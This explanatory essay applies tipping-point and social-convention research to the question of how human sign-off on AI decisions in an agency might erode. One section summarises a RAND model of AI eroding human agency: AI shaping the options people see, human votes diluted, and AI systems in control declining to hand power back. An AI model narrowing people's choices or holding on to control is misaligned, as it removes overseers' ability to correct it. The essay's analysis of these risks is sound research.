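Such a decline can happen without selfish players. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked 140 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. They classified 55% as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% as free riders, who never gave anything. Most students did not fully match what others gave. On average, a student was willing to give about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token of the others'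 average contribution.

If everyone behaved like this average student and expected others to repeat their last contribution, a group that began by giving 8 tokens each would give about 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8 and then 2.1. In the experiment, contributions fell more slowly because students only partly adjusted their beliefs to what they had just seen. The result suggests that checking at sign-off could decline even in an office with no shirkers, if each officer read slightly less carefully than she believed her colleagues did.

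Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) argues that players mainly learn that they earn more by keeping their money. On that view, officers could abandon sign-off after learning how much time it takes, even if their colleagues had not let them down. Preferences may change as well. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found that many participants who began as conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors during the experiment, while few changed in the other direction. If officers changed in the same way, they might not resume sign-off even after seeing their colleagues do so.

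Adding an AI participant does not seem to change the pattern much. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a computer-controlled player labelled as either human or AI. Among 236 participants, contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens out of 100 to 30–40 over ten rounds, and the label made no detectable difference. But participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. The AI was also just another contributor, with no authority over a decision, so the experiment provides evidence about working alongside AI but little evidence about giving it the final say.

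### What punishment changes

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment also played ten rounds in which they could punish one another after seeing what each had given. Punishing someone cost the punisher at least one token and reduced the other player's income by 10% or more. In the last round, average contributions were 18.2 tokens in the fixed groups and 12.3 in the reshuffled ones. Players punished most heavily those who gave far less than the rest, even in reshuffled groups, where the punishers were unlikely to benefit later. When Fehr and Gächter removed the option to punish, contributions dropped at once.

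Punishment has not worked as well everywhere. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished, a standardised measure of group earnings fell by 11% on average. The change ranged from a 44% fall to a 43% rise, depending on the version. Contributions were high even without punishment, which shows that cooperation does not always collapse as it did in Fehr and Gächter's groups.

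In a workplace, the usual penalty is disapproval, which may lose its effect if no further penalty follows. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students play 40 rounds, many more than in most such experiments. When players could fine one another, contributions rose throughout. When they could only send disapproval ratings, contributions peaked in the seventh round and then declined, ending no higher than in groups with neither option. Contributions in those comparison groups unexpectedly recovered for a while about halfway through, which makes the comparison less clear.

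In the restraint model, this kind of habituation would lower *s*. If *g* stayed at 2 and *s* fell from 10 to 5, the tipping point would fall from 80% to 60%. At *s* = 2, disapproval would no longer protect the norm. Disapproval probably loses its effect more slowly among colleagues than among anonymous students, because a colleague who disapproves can also refuse a favour or give a poor reference. An agency could strengthen its effect further by checking a sample of signed files and making careless approval count against promotion.

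## How can a small change overturn a stable norm?

In the payoff models, all organisations were identical, so each would drop sign-off under the same conditions. But one officer might stop signing as soon as a single colleague does, while another would wait for half the office. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that such differences can lead two almost identical groups to behave in opposite ways.

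### A cascade among 100 officers

Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the arithmetic is the same for 100 case officers who might stop signing refusals. Suppose the officers' thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one officer at each number. The officer with a threshold of 0 switches on the unsigned setting without waiting for anybody. That is enough for the officer with a threshold of 1 to follow, those two are enough for the officer with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have abandoned sign-off.

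If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the officer whose threshold is 1, the same officer still stops first, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two people stop. The other 99 keep signing, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe one of the two crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. An inspector who visited the two offices could make the same mistake and conclude that only one cared about sign-off.

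Let *F*(*r*) be the share of officers whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* has stopped this month, *F*(*r*) will have stopped next month, and the process ends when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that everyone stops only if the number of people with a threshold of *L* people or lower exceeds *L* at every level from 0 to one below the size of the group. An office where all 100 officers have a threshold of 1 fails this test at *L* = 0, because no one will stop first. All of them go on signing, even though each would stop after seeing a single defection.

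The result also holds for less artificial lists of thresholds. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

With a standard deviation of 12, the number of officers in the agency not signing would settle at about four. With a standard deviation of 13, and officers reconsidering once a month, the monthly totals would be 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100. For the first eight months, this would look like slow erosion. A reorganisation that brought in a few more sceptics and a few more enthusiasts could raise the standard deviation from 12 to 13 without changing the average.

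Who happens to be in the crowd can matter as much. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from the same population, whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So at most one person riots in just over half of the crowds.

The example of the single changed threshold assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, which is implausible. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of others acting approaches the threshold, and let people change back. With the smaller of their two main amounts of randomness, an officer with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of stopping when only one colleague has stopped. A gap of one in the thresholds therefore rarely holds up a cascade for long, and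 most of the unpredictability disappeared in their simulations. Randomness also started cascades in groups that had too few instigators to start one otherwise. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck in behaviour that does not match its members' preferences.

### Schelling's curve

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used them to explain how neighbourhoods become segregated. Schelling also drew a diagram showing where such processes end. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he applied this kind of model to seminar attendance, volleyball games, jaywalking and bank runs, and found that the same group could have several equilibria.

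The horizontal axis shows how many participants people expect, and the vertical axis shows how many people would then take part. A diagonal line marks the points where the two numbers are equal. A reader can trace the process by going up from the expected number to the curve, across to the diagonal, and then repeating these steps. The table applies them to an office with invented thresholds, in which ten officers would sign no matter what happened.

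| Officers expected to stop signing | Officers who would then stop | Next change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Rises |
| 10 | 10 | None |
| 20 | 16 | Falls |
| 30 | 30 | None |
| 40 | 52 | Rises |
| 50 | 68 | Rises |
| 60 | 78 | Rises |
| 70 | 84 | Rises |
| 80 | 88 | Rises |
| 90 | 90 | None |

The curve meets the diagonal at 10, 30 and 90, so all three are equilibria, but only 10 and 90 are stable. If 12 officers stop instead of 10, only about 11 are willing to keep doing so, and the number falls back to 10. If 31 stop instead of 30, about 32 are willing, and the number climbs to 90. If 29 stop, it falls to 10.

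A crossing is stable if the curve, followed from left to right, passes from above the diagonal to below it, and unstable if it passes from below to above. The unstable crossing, here 30, is the tipping point.

### Why restoring the old conditions may not restore the norm

A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose a backlog makes the unsigned setting more tempting and lowers every officer's threshold by 10, except for the ten who always sign. The curve now lies above the diagonal from 0 to 90. The number who have stopped signing rises from 10 to 16, then to about 24, 40, 68 and 87, and settles at 90.

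The agency then hires temporary staff, clears the backlog, and thresholds return to their old values. The next table shows what happens.

| Conditions | Not signing at the start | Not signing once the office settles |
|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 10 | 10 |
| Backlog lowers thresholds by 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Original thresholds return | 90 | 90 |
| Thresholds rise to 10 above the original | 90 | About 87 |
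| Thresholds rise to 20 above the original | About 87 | 0 |

Officers are free to resume signing whenever the number of defectors falls below their threshold. But restoring the original thresholds brings nobody back, because each officer now sees 90 colleagues who don't sign. Raising thresholds somewhat above their original values brings back only about three officers. The norm recovers once thresholds are 20 above their original values, an increase twice the size of the shift that destroyed the norm.

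In practice, recovery could be harder still, because officers who no longer read files may forget how to judge them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar problem, in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People maintain the shared knowledge through their efforts to learn, and AI that acts on their behalf gives them less reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and a tipping point can occur at a critical level of shared knowledge. The model concerns learning and not final authority, so this loss of knowledge could happen in an office where people still sign everything, but it would leave fewer officers able to take the work back.

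### Chance deviations and long waits

In the earlier examples, the norm could fall only after an officer, a spread of opinions or a workload changed. The economists Peyton Young (1993) and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) showed that a convention can also fall by accident. In their models, people play a coordination game repeatedly. They usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but occasionally they make a mistake or try something else. Most of these deviations die out, but very rarely enough of them coincide to carry the group past the tipping point, where the new behavior becomes the best reply.

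In a hypothetical team of ten officers who watch only one another, each has a 1% chance in any month of letting refusals go out unsigned for some private reason. If enough officers do so in the same month, the rest follow. The expected time before the norm collapses depends heavily on how many officers it takes to make the others follow.

| Deviations needed in the same month | Expected wait |
|---|---|
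| 3 | About 730 years |
| 2 | About 20 years |
| 1 | About 10 months |

If it took 30 simultaneous deviations to overturn the norm in an office of 100, the expected wait would be far longer than the age of the universe. Accidents alone therefore pose little threat to a norm with a high tipping point in a large group. They matter once something else, such as a growing gain from delegating, has lowered the tipping point. In the team of ten, the norm's expected remaining life could then shrink from centuries to months.

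The models also predict which convention a group will follow in the very long run. If three deviations out of ten are enough to end sign-off, restoring it takes eight simultaneous returns. As deviations become rarer, the group spends almost all its time in the convention that takes more of them to leave, which in this office is not signing. Economists call such a convention stochastically stable.

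This prediction assumes that people deviate equally often from both conventions, and it can change if they don't. That assumption is doubtful here, and the difference probably works against sign-off, because trying the unsigned setting saves an officer hours, while going back to reading files takes hours. The theory also applies to sign-off only while disapproval is strong enough to make it a convention.

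### Who watches whom

An officer seldom sees what everyone in the office is doing. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50%, who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people have joined and she gives everyone equal weight, she stays out. But if she counts each friend twice, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

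Friendships can block a cascade as easily as help one. When Granovetter's team added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, most of their simulations most commonly ended with one rioter instead of 100, presumably because the person with the next threshold often didn't give enough weight to those who had already joined. In the crowd where no one had a threshold of 1, friendships rarely brought the total above five to ten rioters. Their effect in that crowd was largest when people were friends with about a quarter of the others, which Granovetter could not explain.

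Accidental tipping also happens sooner when people are divided into small, separate groups. With ten isolated teams like the one above, each needing three deviations, the first team would tip after about 73 years on average. Whether the change then spread would depend on contact between the teams.

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated contacts of this kind. Their ordinary agents stayed in one place and adopted whichever behaviour they had seen most often among their neighbours, while a committed minority sometimes swapped places with neighbours. In many versions, the minority's behaviour eventually spread to everyone, so the useful measure was how long this took. Movement by the minority shortened that time the most. By analogy, an officer who never signs and often transfers between teams could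 do more damage than one who stays put. However, the simulated agents lost nothing by switching and faced no disapproval, and an office might reorganise or replace its software long before even an inevitable change arrived.

### RAND's model of how people lose control of decisions

Thresholds help explain when people follow one another, but they do not measure how much power people have left. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux try to measure that power using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

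They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, suppose the benefits agency has an appeals panel of three officers who decide by majority. Any two officers form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all entirely human. If the agency adds two AI systems with full votes, a majority needs three of the five members, and only one of the ten minimal coalitions is entirely human. If one officer then retires and isn't replaced, a majority needs three of four, and the two remaining officers can no longer decide anything without an AI system's agreement.

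The retirement is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, and the AI systems' votes are an example of AI enfranchisement. They also describe agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide. Software might offer an officer a choice between refusing a claim and referring it for a fraud investigation, and leave out a partial award. She would still make the final decision, but only between those two options. Through agenda control, using AI for advice can turn into giving it authority, even though human sign-off is still required.

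Moon and Boudreaux use the mathematics of their model to derive an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether people have lost control in that state depends on who is in the coalition, because a human dictator would satisfy the condition too.

The model takes the spread of AI into decision-making groups as an input and calculates how coalitions change when AI members are added or human members are removed. It does not forecast that institutions will make these changes. The claim that the loss could become irreversible also rests on arguments from outside the model. Boudreaux gives them in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

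These arguments are plausible, but they don't all imply the same tipping point. An agency could lose its expertise while every minimal coalition still included an officer, long before it reached the formal end state. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend setting minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. For example, an agency could switch its software off for a week to see whether its officers could still handle the claims.

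They also hope that tracking coalitions over time will reveal when the loss of human control is accelerating. In the office where the number of defectors rose from 12 to 16, 23, 45 and then 94, the acceleration would have become obvious only a month or two before the norm collapsed.

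## How large must a committed minority be?

In the threshold models, an officer who stops signing may start again if too few colleagues join her. Members of a committed minority never go back, so everyone else keeps encountering the alternative. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends largely on how many such encounters it takes to change one person's behaviour. Estimates range from about 10% of a group in a simple model of conversation to about 25% in the best-known experiment, and from 2% to 67% in groups of AI agents. These figures are all for conventions such as names, and none measures how many people it would take to give AI the final say.

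### A model with two names

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which people or simulated agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analysed a version with two names. Suppose everyone in the benefits agency calls a rejected claim a "refusal", except a few committed officers who always call it a "denial".

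At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says one of the names she knows to a randomly chosen listener. If the name is new to the listener, he adds it to his list. If he already knows it, both keep only that name. An officer who knows only "refusal" learns "denial" the first time she hears it. If she hears "denial" again, she forgets "refusal". But if a colleague says "refusal" to her first, or she says it to someone who knows it, she forgets "denial". The committed officers never forget their name or learn the other.

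Let *o* be the share of the group who know only the old name, *n* the share of ordinary members who know only the new one, *b* the share who know both, and *p* the committed share. In a very large group, *o* changes at the rate

*b*² + *bo* − *no* − *po*.

On balance, the first two terms come from conversations in which people return to the old name, and the last two from conversations in which they learn the new one. If *p* is small, the terms cancel out while most people still use the old name, but once *p* passes 9.79%, they cancel out only when the old name has disappeared.

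The collapse is abrupt. Just below the threshold, about 65% of the group know only the old name, 16% know both, 10% have switched to the new one, and the rest are the committed members. Slightly above the threshold, the share who know only the old name falls to zero.

In a finite group, the committed minority always wins eventually, so the threshold separates long waits from short ones. Doubling the size of the group roughly squares the wait below the threshold, but adds only a fixed amount of time above it. Shymanski's simulations, in which small minorities usually won given enough time, are therefore consistent with a threshold.

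The 10% figure depends on the assumptions. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold can be anywhere from 10% to 40% if people vary in how strongly they are committed to a name. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority is enough when the rest of the group is divided among many opinions. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) models a group in which both the minority and the majority have members who never change their minds. This would better fit an office where some officers sign out of conviction.

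Xie and colleagues say that their model suits opinions that people can change easily or without thinking. An officer loses nothing by starting to say "denial", but if she stops reading files, she changes how she spends her day and may have to answer for a wrongful refusal.

### Ten groups and a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw each other's answers and moved to new partners. They did not know how large the group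 was or which member they were playing with.

Every group soon settled on a name. Confederates of the researchers then all began typing the same new name and kept typing it until the end. The design allowed confederates to make up 15% to 35% of a group, and the other players could not identify them.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. Some players had tried it and gone back. In groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others had switched, and at 31% everyone had. In two groups of the same size, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

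At first, players earned more by keeping the old name than by switching to the confederates' new one. When confederates made up a quarter of a group, a player who kept the old name matched about three partners in four and earned an average of 5 cents a round, while someone who switched early lost about 5 cents a round. The confederates succeeded because they kept using the new name, which gave some players an unusual run of encounters with it.

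### Why a quarter?

Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each person uses whichever name she has met most often in her last *M* encounters. With *M* between 9 and 13, the model fitted the players' behaviour well and correctly predicted 80% of their choices. With *M* set at 12, it predicts a threshold of 24.3% in a large group.

A rough calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose 25% of a very large group are confederates, and every other player remembers the names her last 12 partners used and settles ties with a coin toss. At first, about 3% of the ordinary players will have met the new name often enough to adopt it. Others then meet it more often, so the share rises to about 5%, then 7%, and so on until everyone has switched. If only 20% are confederates, the share rises from 1.2% to about 1.6% and stops there. The new name takes over only if confederates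 make up more than about 24% of the group.

The threshold is higher than in the two-name model because people are harder to persuade. In that model, someone can give up the old name after hearing the new one twice, whereas a player who remembers 12 partners must have heard the new name at least six times. Longer memories raise the threshold further because players are less likely to hear the new name that often by chance. In the simulations, a minority of slightly more than 10% could overturn the convention when players remembered four encounters, but it took 40% when they remembered 100.

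The practice of human sign-off might therefore be harder to overturn if officers judged what was normal by years of experience instead of the past two weeks. High staff turnover would make it easier to overturn, because new officers have not spent years seeing colleagues sign.

### What the 25% leaves out

Centola and colleagues state that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value, but the figure has spread widely. In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, Özden (2024) traces it from university publicity to newspaper columns and climate campaigns, and argues that the experiment provides very little evidence about issues people care about.

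Özden objects that nobody minds whether a stranger's face is called Mary or Sarah, whereas eating meat, for example, is part of people's traditions. Özden mentions research that put the tipping point for replacing single-use cups with reusable mugs at 50% to 65%, even though the stakes were low. Another objection is that the players earned money by matching, while people who adopt a new practice often have to pay for it. Özden also notes that the players met one at a time, whereas people usually learn what is normal from groups of friends, social media and the news.

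The objection about payment is only partly right. Many real conventions reward people for matching, and the payments gave people a reason to keep the old name until the new one had spread. But they also ensured that nobody could gain by abandoning the convention alone, whereas an officer who stops signing does gain.

Ten groups are also too few to locate a threshold precisely. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the experiment shows only that the threshold for these players lay in or near that range. The trials were short as well, averaging about 45 encounters per player. In simulations of that length with 1,000 agents, minorities of 25% to 30% did not always convert the whole group, although almost all did within 100 encounters. A longer experiment might have produced more complete conversions and given a smaller minority time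 to succeed.

Centola and colleagues partly address the objection about attachment in their supplementary material, where they simulated people who preferred one name to the other. Each person multiplied how often she had encountered a name by how much she valued matching on it, then chose the name with the higher result. Even when people valued the old name twice as much as the new one, a committed minority could overturn it. When they valued the new name twice as much, less than 10% of the group was enough.

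The main paper says that attachment to the old convention would raise the required minority only marginally. This seems right only for weak attachments. For people who value the old name twice as much, the rough calculation gives a threshold of about 43%.

| How people choose | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| No preference, memory of 4 encounters | Just over 10% |
| No preference, memory of 12 | About 24% |
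| No preference, memory of 100 | About 40% |
| Value the new name twice as much, memory of 12 | Under 10% |
| Value the old name twice as much, memory of 12 | About 43% (rough calculation) |

The last two rows also describe the same group moving in opposite directions. Suppose officers want to do what their colleagues do, but value matching them on the unsigned setting twice as much as on signing. A committed group of under 10% could then end sign-off, while about 43% would have to commit to signing to restore it.

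These simulated preferences count as much as a fixed number of encounters with the new name, so enough encounters always outweigh them. An officer who thinks it wrong for software to refuse a claim on its own might keep that view however often they see it done. People may also keep an unwanted norm because they fear standing out or associate the alternative with a rival group, and the simulations include neither motive.

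### Groups of language models

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also play the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested four models. They usually formed groups of 24 copies of one model and had the copies play repeated games in pairs, with each copy choosing a letter. They gave each copy a record of its last few games and told it to maximise its own score, which rose when the two choices matched. The instructions did not mention that the copy belonged to a group.

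The groups formed conventions without central direction, but they favored some letters over others. When the options were Q and M, individual copies with no record of earlier rounds chose each about half the time, yet groups settled on M more often. The bias developed during play. In one model, copies that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time. Copies that had failed to match with Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time.

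The researchers then gave every copy a record of complete agreement on one letter and added committed copies that always played the other. Overturning M took a larger committed group than overturning Q. Across the models, the smallest successful group ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, so it was not always a minority. One model's groups abandoned Q without any committed copies.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also argued that the rules, under which agents keep a name that has just worked, made agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that keeping the first successful name would prevent agreement across a group, because different pairs start with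 different names. When asked, the models also assumed they were playing against a single partner.

The committed minorities provide Flint Ashery and colleagues' best evidence that the agents were not just following a remembered script. An agent following one would keep playing the established letter, since that is the standard advice once everyone agrees. The agents switched when their recent partners did, so their behaviour depended at least partly on what had happened in the game. This does not make them good stand-ins for people, and the researchers do not treat them that way.

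### Easier in one direction than the other

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured thresholds for many pairs of words, including names of emotions and colours, using four other models and a mathematical approximation for very large groups. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For another pair in the same groups, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. In the most extreme case, a group switched from one word to another without any committed agents, and no committed group, however large, could switch it back.

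All the words earned the same reward, so the asymmetry came from how the models responded to different histories. The threshold therefore depends on which convention is being replaced and which is replacing it. A convention that has survived a minority promoting one alternative may still be overturned by a minority promoting another.

Flint and colleagues also found that moving a group to a new convention through an intermediate one sometimes takes fewer committed agents than moving it directly. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate convention reduced the total commitment needed, and longer routes did so even less often. The finding is relevant to human sign-off because organisations seldom go straight from signing every decision to signing none. They might first exempt small claims, or review only a sample. But these compromises differ in cost and risk, whereas the words in the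 simulations were equally rewarding. The simulations therefore can't show whether a partial exemption would make full delegation more likely.

Thresholds also depend on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed the measured behaviour of four language models. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 16% if the committed agents were scattered at random, 3% if they were the best-connected agents, and 35% if they were the least connected. This ranking held in every condition, but the thresholds varied greatly between models. By analogy, a senior officer whom the whole agency watches could affect sign-off more than several officers who work alone.

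For most of the models, a randomly placed minority also needed fewer members in a network than in a group where everyone could meet everyone. One model showed the opposite when the minority was trying to displace the word that the model's groups naturally favoured. Passaro and colleagues therefore warn against generalising before researchers have tested more models. The models tested so far are older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

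### AI agents as a minority among people

Software could have played the confederates' part in the face-naming experiment, since the confederates only had to type one name repeatedly. One review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes them as computer bots, though Centola and colleagues call them confederates. The players could not tell them from ordinary participants, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow a minority they knew or suspected to be AI.

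No published experiment appears to have introduced committed AI agents into a human group that already had a convention. The closest is *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 127 people from universities in China. In groups of 24, randomly paired players each wrote a one-sentence description of the same abstract shape and earned more when their descriptions were similar. They played 40 rounds, knowing that some partners might be AI. The proportion of AI agents varied between groups, and the agents were free to adapt their wording. The researchers scored how similar the final descriptions were.

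| AI share of the group | People in the group | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree, a larger number got in the way, and a large majority produced agreement on the agents' way of describing the shape. When agents made up at least 33.3% of a group, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. People tended to describe the shape by comparing it to a real thing, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by AI listed triangles and squares.

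In a further group, also one-third AI, Chen and colleagues instructed the agents to keep their own wording as far as possible, which was the closest any of their conditions came to a committed minority. The agents did not win the group over, and agreement fell by another 9.6%, although the agents had more influence on the ideas in the descriptions, relative to their influence on the vocabulary. By the standard of the face-naming experiment, a third should have been more than enough. However, these agents strongly preferred their own wording but were not absolutely committed to it, and there was no established convention for them to overturn. A whole sentence also leaves far more room for disagreement than a name. Since each condition had only one group of 24, some of the differences may be due to the particular people who took part.

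Another experiment suggests that people and AI have trouble forming conventions together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people developed shared ways of describing things, as did pairs of AI systems, but mixed pairs did not. Mixed pairs still failed when the AI was prompted to write messages closer to human length, even though people could then no longer reliably tell that their partner was an AI. This may make it harder for AI agents to work out a new convention with people. It would be less of an obstacle to a committed minority, which only has to keep using the same convention.

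Other mixed experiments address different questions. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put 5, 10 or 15 AI agents in groups of 20, but the players chose between roads, where players do better by avoiding the crowd than by joining it. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) used networks that were half human and half AI, so neither side was a minority. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), one person discussed topics with three AI agents, and in some sessions a single agent dissented. That design tests how one person's opinion changes, not whether a group gives up a convention.

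People may also discount AI participants. When Chen and colleagues later showed players some of their own exchanges, players in the groups with up to 50% AI were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI agent had written it. In the group with 75% AI, this reluctance disappeared and may have reversed, although that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than players in the group with 12.5% AI did, which suggests that people can follow a convention led by AI without fully agreeing with it.

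In these experiments, AI agents could influence a shared way of describing something but had no authority over anyone's decision. In the benefits agency, an AI minority would struggle to change the norm because an officer's expectations are about her colleagues. If the software doesn't sign, she won't conclude that "people here no longer sign," since nobody ever expected the software to sign. AI agents could shift her expectations if she mistook them for other officers, perhaps in an online forum for benefits staff, or came to see them as colleagues whose practice counted.

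AI agents could have a more direct effect where sign-off really is a convention. If organisations left it to agents to exchange decisions and records, the agents might form their own convention about whether a file needs a human signature. It would then matter that the size of the minority needed to change a convention varies widely across groups of language models. An organisation could still require its own staff to approve every decision, but it would have one less practical reason to do so if none of its partners' systems checked for a signature.

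## Why do some unwanted norms resist change?

In the experiments on names, nobody minded which name won. But a rule can survive after nearly everyone has come to dislike it, even when people know how many others dislike it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created such rules in a laboratory with 1,020 students, divided into 54 groups ("societies") across nine conditions.

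### Blue, green and the price of standing out

Each group had 20 members, except in one condition with groups of ten. In every round, a computer paired the players at random and each chose blue or green. An early draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), gives the payoffs. At first, everyone earned 30 points for blue and 20 for green, so every group settled on blue. From the second round on, each player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance per round of permanently switching to a preference for green, after which she earned 30 points for green and 20 for blue. On average, most players preferred green by round 8, and 96% did by round 31, the last. Everyone knew how preferences were changing, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain why a group stayed with blue.

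When two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every player in the group who had chosen the other colour. The first player to try green therefore lost 19 × 4 = 76 points for the sake of a 10-point gain, while her partner lost only 4.

The tipping threshold follows from these payoffs. Let *b* be the benefit of choosing green for someone who prefers it, *p* the penalty for being the only one to choose it, and *q* the share of other players who choose green. If she chooses green, she meets a blue player with probability 1 − *q* and then loses *p*(1 − *q*), so her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². If she chooses blue, it is *pq*². Green is the better choice when

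*b* > *p*(1 − *q*)² − *pq*² = *p*(1 − 2*q*),

which means when *q* is greater than 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*. With *b* = 10 and *p* = 76, the threshold is 43%. Raising the payoff for green to 50 makes *b* = 30 and lowers the threshold to 30%. Cutting the penalty from 4 points per player to 1 makes *p* = 19 and lowers it to just under 24%, which Andreoni and colleagues call 23%.

Some players will move earlier because they think others will follow. If a player believes that choosing green will bring the change forward by *γ* rounds, her individual threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p*. She is willing to go first if this is zero or less. In the baseline condition, she must believe she can bring the change forward by at least 6.6 rounds. At the 30% threshold, 1.5 rounds is enough, and at the 23% threshold, 0.9 rounds is enough.

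Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the players' choices that *γ* averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. On a bell curve with those values, about one player in 200 would go first in the baseline condition, compared with more than half at a 30% threshold and two-thirds at 23%. A modest difference in the threshold can therefore decide whether any change happens. In the researchers' simulations, change was almost certain when the threshold was below 35% and quickly became very unlikely above it.

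### What the groups did

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
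| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

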